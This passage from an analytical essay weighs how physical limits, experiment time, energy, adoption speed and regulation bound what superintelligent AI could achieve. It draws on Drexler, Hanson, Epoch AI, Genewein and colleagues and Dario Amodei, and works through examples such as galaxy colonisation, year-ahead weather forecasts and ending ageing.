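Other outcomes lie between the two. Known law seems to permit them, but nobody knows how much they would cost or how long they would take, and nobody has a complete design. Drexler's main proposal, atomically precise manufacturing, is one of these. It would build large objects out of tiny parts, with atomic precision. Open Philanthropy (2015) describes his first book, *Engines of Creation*, as an attempt to estimate the boundary between what is likely to be possible and what isn't. In a brief review of the field, Open Philanthropy found little consensus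 about whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it, or when it might be developed.

*My Critique Of Drexler*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, accepts that physical law allows the manufacturing Drexler described, but notes that this is little guide to how soon it will come. Drexler's conclusions are consistent with technology reaching the physical limits after a few more centuries at its current growth rate, or after millennia at a tenth of that rate. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, and inferred that one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, his percentages give roughly 60 to 240 years. One commenter replied that the estimate assumes human minds do the work, and that machine intelligence could speed it up.

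Epoch AI suggests making that disagreement more precise by choosing one technology and defining it exactly. The forecaster would then state how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and estimate how long those workers would need. Most estimates of AI's effects concern economic growth, but nobody could infer from a hundredfold rise in world output whether people had reached other stars or terrorists had new biological weapons.

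This also helps with agents that nobody can model. If a forecaster shows that a billion AI systems, each as good as a top human expert, could develop some technology within three years, then a billion smarter systems could too, even if nobody can say how. If the billion experts would fail, smarter systems might still succeed, but the forecaster has at least learned which step the experts couldn't complete. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds the very rapid progress in AI itself quite plausible, but objects that hardly anyone has worked out how hard the spacecraft would be to build.

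### What thinking can't hurry

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that apply to any superintelligence. The last column below adds an example of what each kind rules out.

| Limit | What it covers | Something it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, and limits on the heat, speed and density of computation | Getting a reply from Mars in under six minutes |
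| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace with enough precision | Observing five years of a drug's side effects in one year |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and building the others takes time and energy | Putting a tonne into orbit with less than 30 billion joules |
| Ignorance | Missing knowledge and imprecise measurements | Reading a lost letter of which no trace survives |
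| Complexity theory | Problems that take too many steps | Perfect chess on boards of any size |
| Logic | Questions that no algorithm can always answer | A program that can tell of every program whether it stops |

The second and third rows affect most practical projects. If a project needs n rounds of experiments, each building on the results of the last, and the shortest useful round takes a time τ, then the project takes at least

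T = n · τ.

Eight rounds of six-month animal tests take four years, however fast the agent thinks between them. Running a thousand tests side by side may let it learn enough from each round to need only four rounds.

Moving matter takes energy, and an agent has to collect that energy first. In a study described by Epoch AI, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a published design for self-copying probes with a method for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe within decades. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and the sunlight that falls on the planet would take over 300,000 years to supply that energy. The plan takes only decades because the first rock mined is made into solar collectors, which power the mining of more rock.

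Growth of this kind can be very fast. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. If each doubling took four weeks, one megawatt of these panels would grow to match humanity's total energy use in just under two years. This calculation leaves out the mines and land required, and opposition from people who would lose that land.

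Other people and AI systems can respond to an agent's actions by refusing permission, copying its methods or defending themselves. Whether this slows the agent depends partly on its goals. For example, an agent that respects the law has to wait for a building permit, while one that doesn't may start building without one. A forecaster therefore can't treat human rules as a physical limit.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

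In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates such bottlenecks with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He names five other things that can limit progress: the speed of the outside world, lack of data, unpredictability, the need for human permission, and physical law.

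Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they would make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. His main evidence is that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one discovery a year, and that a small number of researchers make these discoveries. Biologists have known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

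That example is a little weaker than it looks, because part of those 25 years went into experiments that showed what the bacterial system does. More intelligent biologists would have had to do those experiments too, though they might have started sooner.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both mean progress at least 100 times faster than now, but he doubts the one-year case because of the delay at the start. The first results have to wait for several rounds of experiments, and after that many projects can produce results at once.

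Amodei keeps the same definition of powerful AI in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. His forecasts have become more public since then. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported in September that Amodei expects AI to help cure most diseases within five to ten years. In November he told investors in Anthropic's share offering that AI could end cancer within a decade. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and doctors called this timeline impossible. Amodei had a financial interest in optimism when he spoke to investors, and he warned in 2024 that AI companies praising AI's benefits can sound like propagandists.

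By his own figures, a decade seems optimistic but not absurd. He wrote in 2024 that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and that a fall of 95% or more seems possible. At ten times that pace, death rates would fall by 87% in ten years and 95% in fifteen.

No law of nature makes Amodei's timeline impossible. But drug company executives and medical experts argue that AI can't bypass drug development, clinical trials and approval, according to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. Amodei answers that trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work. A trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large, so a trial of a drug that saves nearly everyone quickly shows that it works. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months.

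### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, place the bottleneck later, in the time people and organisations take to change how they work. As Genewein and colleagues summarise this view, AI's effects could be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt. The history of electrification offers some support. Factories began installing electric motors in the late 19th century, but large productivity gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt the factories around the motors.

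Genewein and colleagues describe an opposing trend. If the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four a year, which they consider conservative, a task that costs a billion dollars now will cost less than a thousand dollars in ten years. This helps where price is the obstacle, but a hospital that takes three years to approve a new procedure won't necessarily approve it faster because the software is cheaper.

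The physical bounds can't settle how long slow adoption will last, because slow adoption is a pattern in how institutions behave. The pattern also applies unevenly. A new company can organise itself around AI from the first day, and someone using AI to attack a power grid doesn't have to wait for the grid's operators to adopt it.

### Ways round a bottleneck

Amodei himself makes much of the case against relying on bottlenecks. He expects them to limit intelligence less over time, as AI systems find ways around them. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or persuade a country to run faster trials. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay, thinks he still underestimates this. The essay mostly describes AI systems that match top humans but work faster, and the commenter sees no argument that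 progress would stop there. In a note, Amodei says he expects AI to keep getting smarter, but thinks other factors will eventually limit what the extra intelligence achieves.

Finding the structure of a protein used to take a laboratory months or years. The AI system AlphaFold now predicts many structures in minutes, but this shortcut depended on decades of slow experiments, because AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out.

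A forecaster can ask whether a delay is part of the outcome or comes only from the usual method. Confirming that patients are alive five years after treatment takes at least five years, but a scan may be enough to confirm that their tumours are gone. More intelligence often removes delays that come only from the method, so a forecast that relies on such a delay should have a wide margin.

### Finite is not modest, and large is not unlimited

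Landauer's limit leaves room for chips to become roughly three million times more efficient, so the fact that their efficiency is finite doesn't mean AI must soon level off. A superintelligence would be enormously capable, but it still couldn't necessarily do everything people imagine, or do it quickly. It is easy to get either point wrong, and Amodei rejects a version of each mistake. He doesn't expect superior intelligence to transform the world within days, and he finds it equally implausible that it would add very little.

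Both mistakes come from not comparing what the law allows with what the outcome requires. If the ratio of the first to the second is below 1, the outcome won't happen. If it is far above 1, that particular limit is irrelevant. Often, as in the threshold argument, nobody knows how much the outcome requires, and then the forecaster can't use the limit to settle the question.

### Occupying the galaxy within 1,000 years

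The Milky Way's disc is about 100,000 light years across, and its far edge is about 77,000 light years from the Earth. Nothing that leaves the Earth can travel more than 1,000 light years in 1,000 years, so a forecaster can rule out an agent from the Earth reaching the far edge in that time. An agent that set out today could reach at most about 0.04% of the disc's area in those 1,000 years, however intelligent it was.

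The forecast depends on some details that are easy to leave out:

- The 1,000 years must be years on the Earth. Travellers close enough to the speed of light could reach the far edge in 1,000 years by their own clocks, but each kilogram of their ship would need a kinetic energy 76 times its own mass-energy.
- The agent must start from the Earth. A civilisation that began spreading from elsewhere long ago could already be most of the way across.
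- Relativity must hold, so the forecast needs a small allowance for new physics.

With a deadline of two million years, the speed of light no longer rules out occupying the galaxy. Suppose self-copying probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and stop for 100 years every 10 light years to build more probes. They would reach the galaxy's far edge in about 1.5 million years. Designs like the one Armstrong and Sandberg used are an argument that occupying the galaxy in that time is possible.

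### Forecasting one city's weather a year ahead

Can any agent say today whether it will rain in Paris on a named day next year? No single law answers this as cleanly as the speed of light answers some other questions, but forecast horizons grow so slowly with better data that a rough calculation is enough. Useful forecasts reach about ten days. Zhang and colleagues expect the first tenfold improvement in measurement to add at most five days. If every tenfold improvement added five, reaching a year would take 71 of them, and an error of one degree would have to shrink to 10^-71 degrees. The random motion of molecules alone makes the temperature of a cubic metre of air vary by about 4 × 10^-11 degrees, so measuring it more precisely stops being meaningful after ten or eleven improvements, when forecasts would reach about two months ahead.

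The forecaster can be very confident that no agent will manage this by observation and calculation alone. Taking account of slow patterns such as El Niño may give slightly more accurate odds than old records alone.

The confident "no" covers only an agent that observes the weather without trying to change it. When 10 millimetres of rain fall on Paris in a day, the condensing water releases about 2.5 × 10^15 joules, an average of 29 gigawatts, which is less than France's nuclear power stations can generate. Nobody knows how to use such power to keep a city dry, but the amount of energy doesn't rule it out.

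### Ending ageing within ten years

An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Here, "ending ageing" means finding a treatment that stops this rise. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't forbid such a treatment, because it requires disorder to increase only in isolated systems, and a body takes in food and gives off heat. Repairing the body would increase disorder elsewhere. A forecaster can't use the limits on computation to rule out the treatment either, because nobody knows how much computation it would take to find one.

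Existence arguments are also incomplete. Amodei mentions turtles that live for 200 years and drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%. These examples show that humans haven't reached a limit that applies to all animals. But they don't show how to keep a human body from ageing, and he says there is no guarantee that people can extend their lives indefinitely.

Testing a treatment for aging takes a minimum amount of real time, but surprisingly little. Amodei notes that even if someone doubled the human lifespan within ten years, they might not know it yet. It would be faster to prove that a treatment stops the risk of dying from rising with age. In a trial of 10,000 treated and 10,000 untreated people aged 60, whose risk of dying starts at about 1% a year, about 610 untreated people would die within five years, compared with 490 treated people if the treatment stopped the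 rise completely. Chance would rarely produce such a gap. Five years of testing would leave five for finding the treatment, and no known limit determines whether that is enough. The trial still couldn't show that the treatment keeps working for fifty years.

As Genewein and colleagues warn, the limits in their table rarely settle whether a concrete capability, such as slowing human ageing, is possible. A forecaster has to estimate the chance from biology instead, by looking at how quickly researchers have made progress in slowing ageing in animals and how often such results carry over to people. The estimate also depends on how the question is worded, because proving that a treatment works in 10,000 volunteers is much easier than getting it to eight billion people by the same date.
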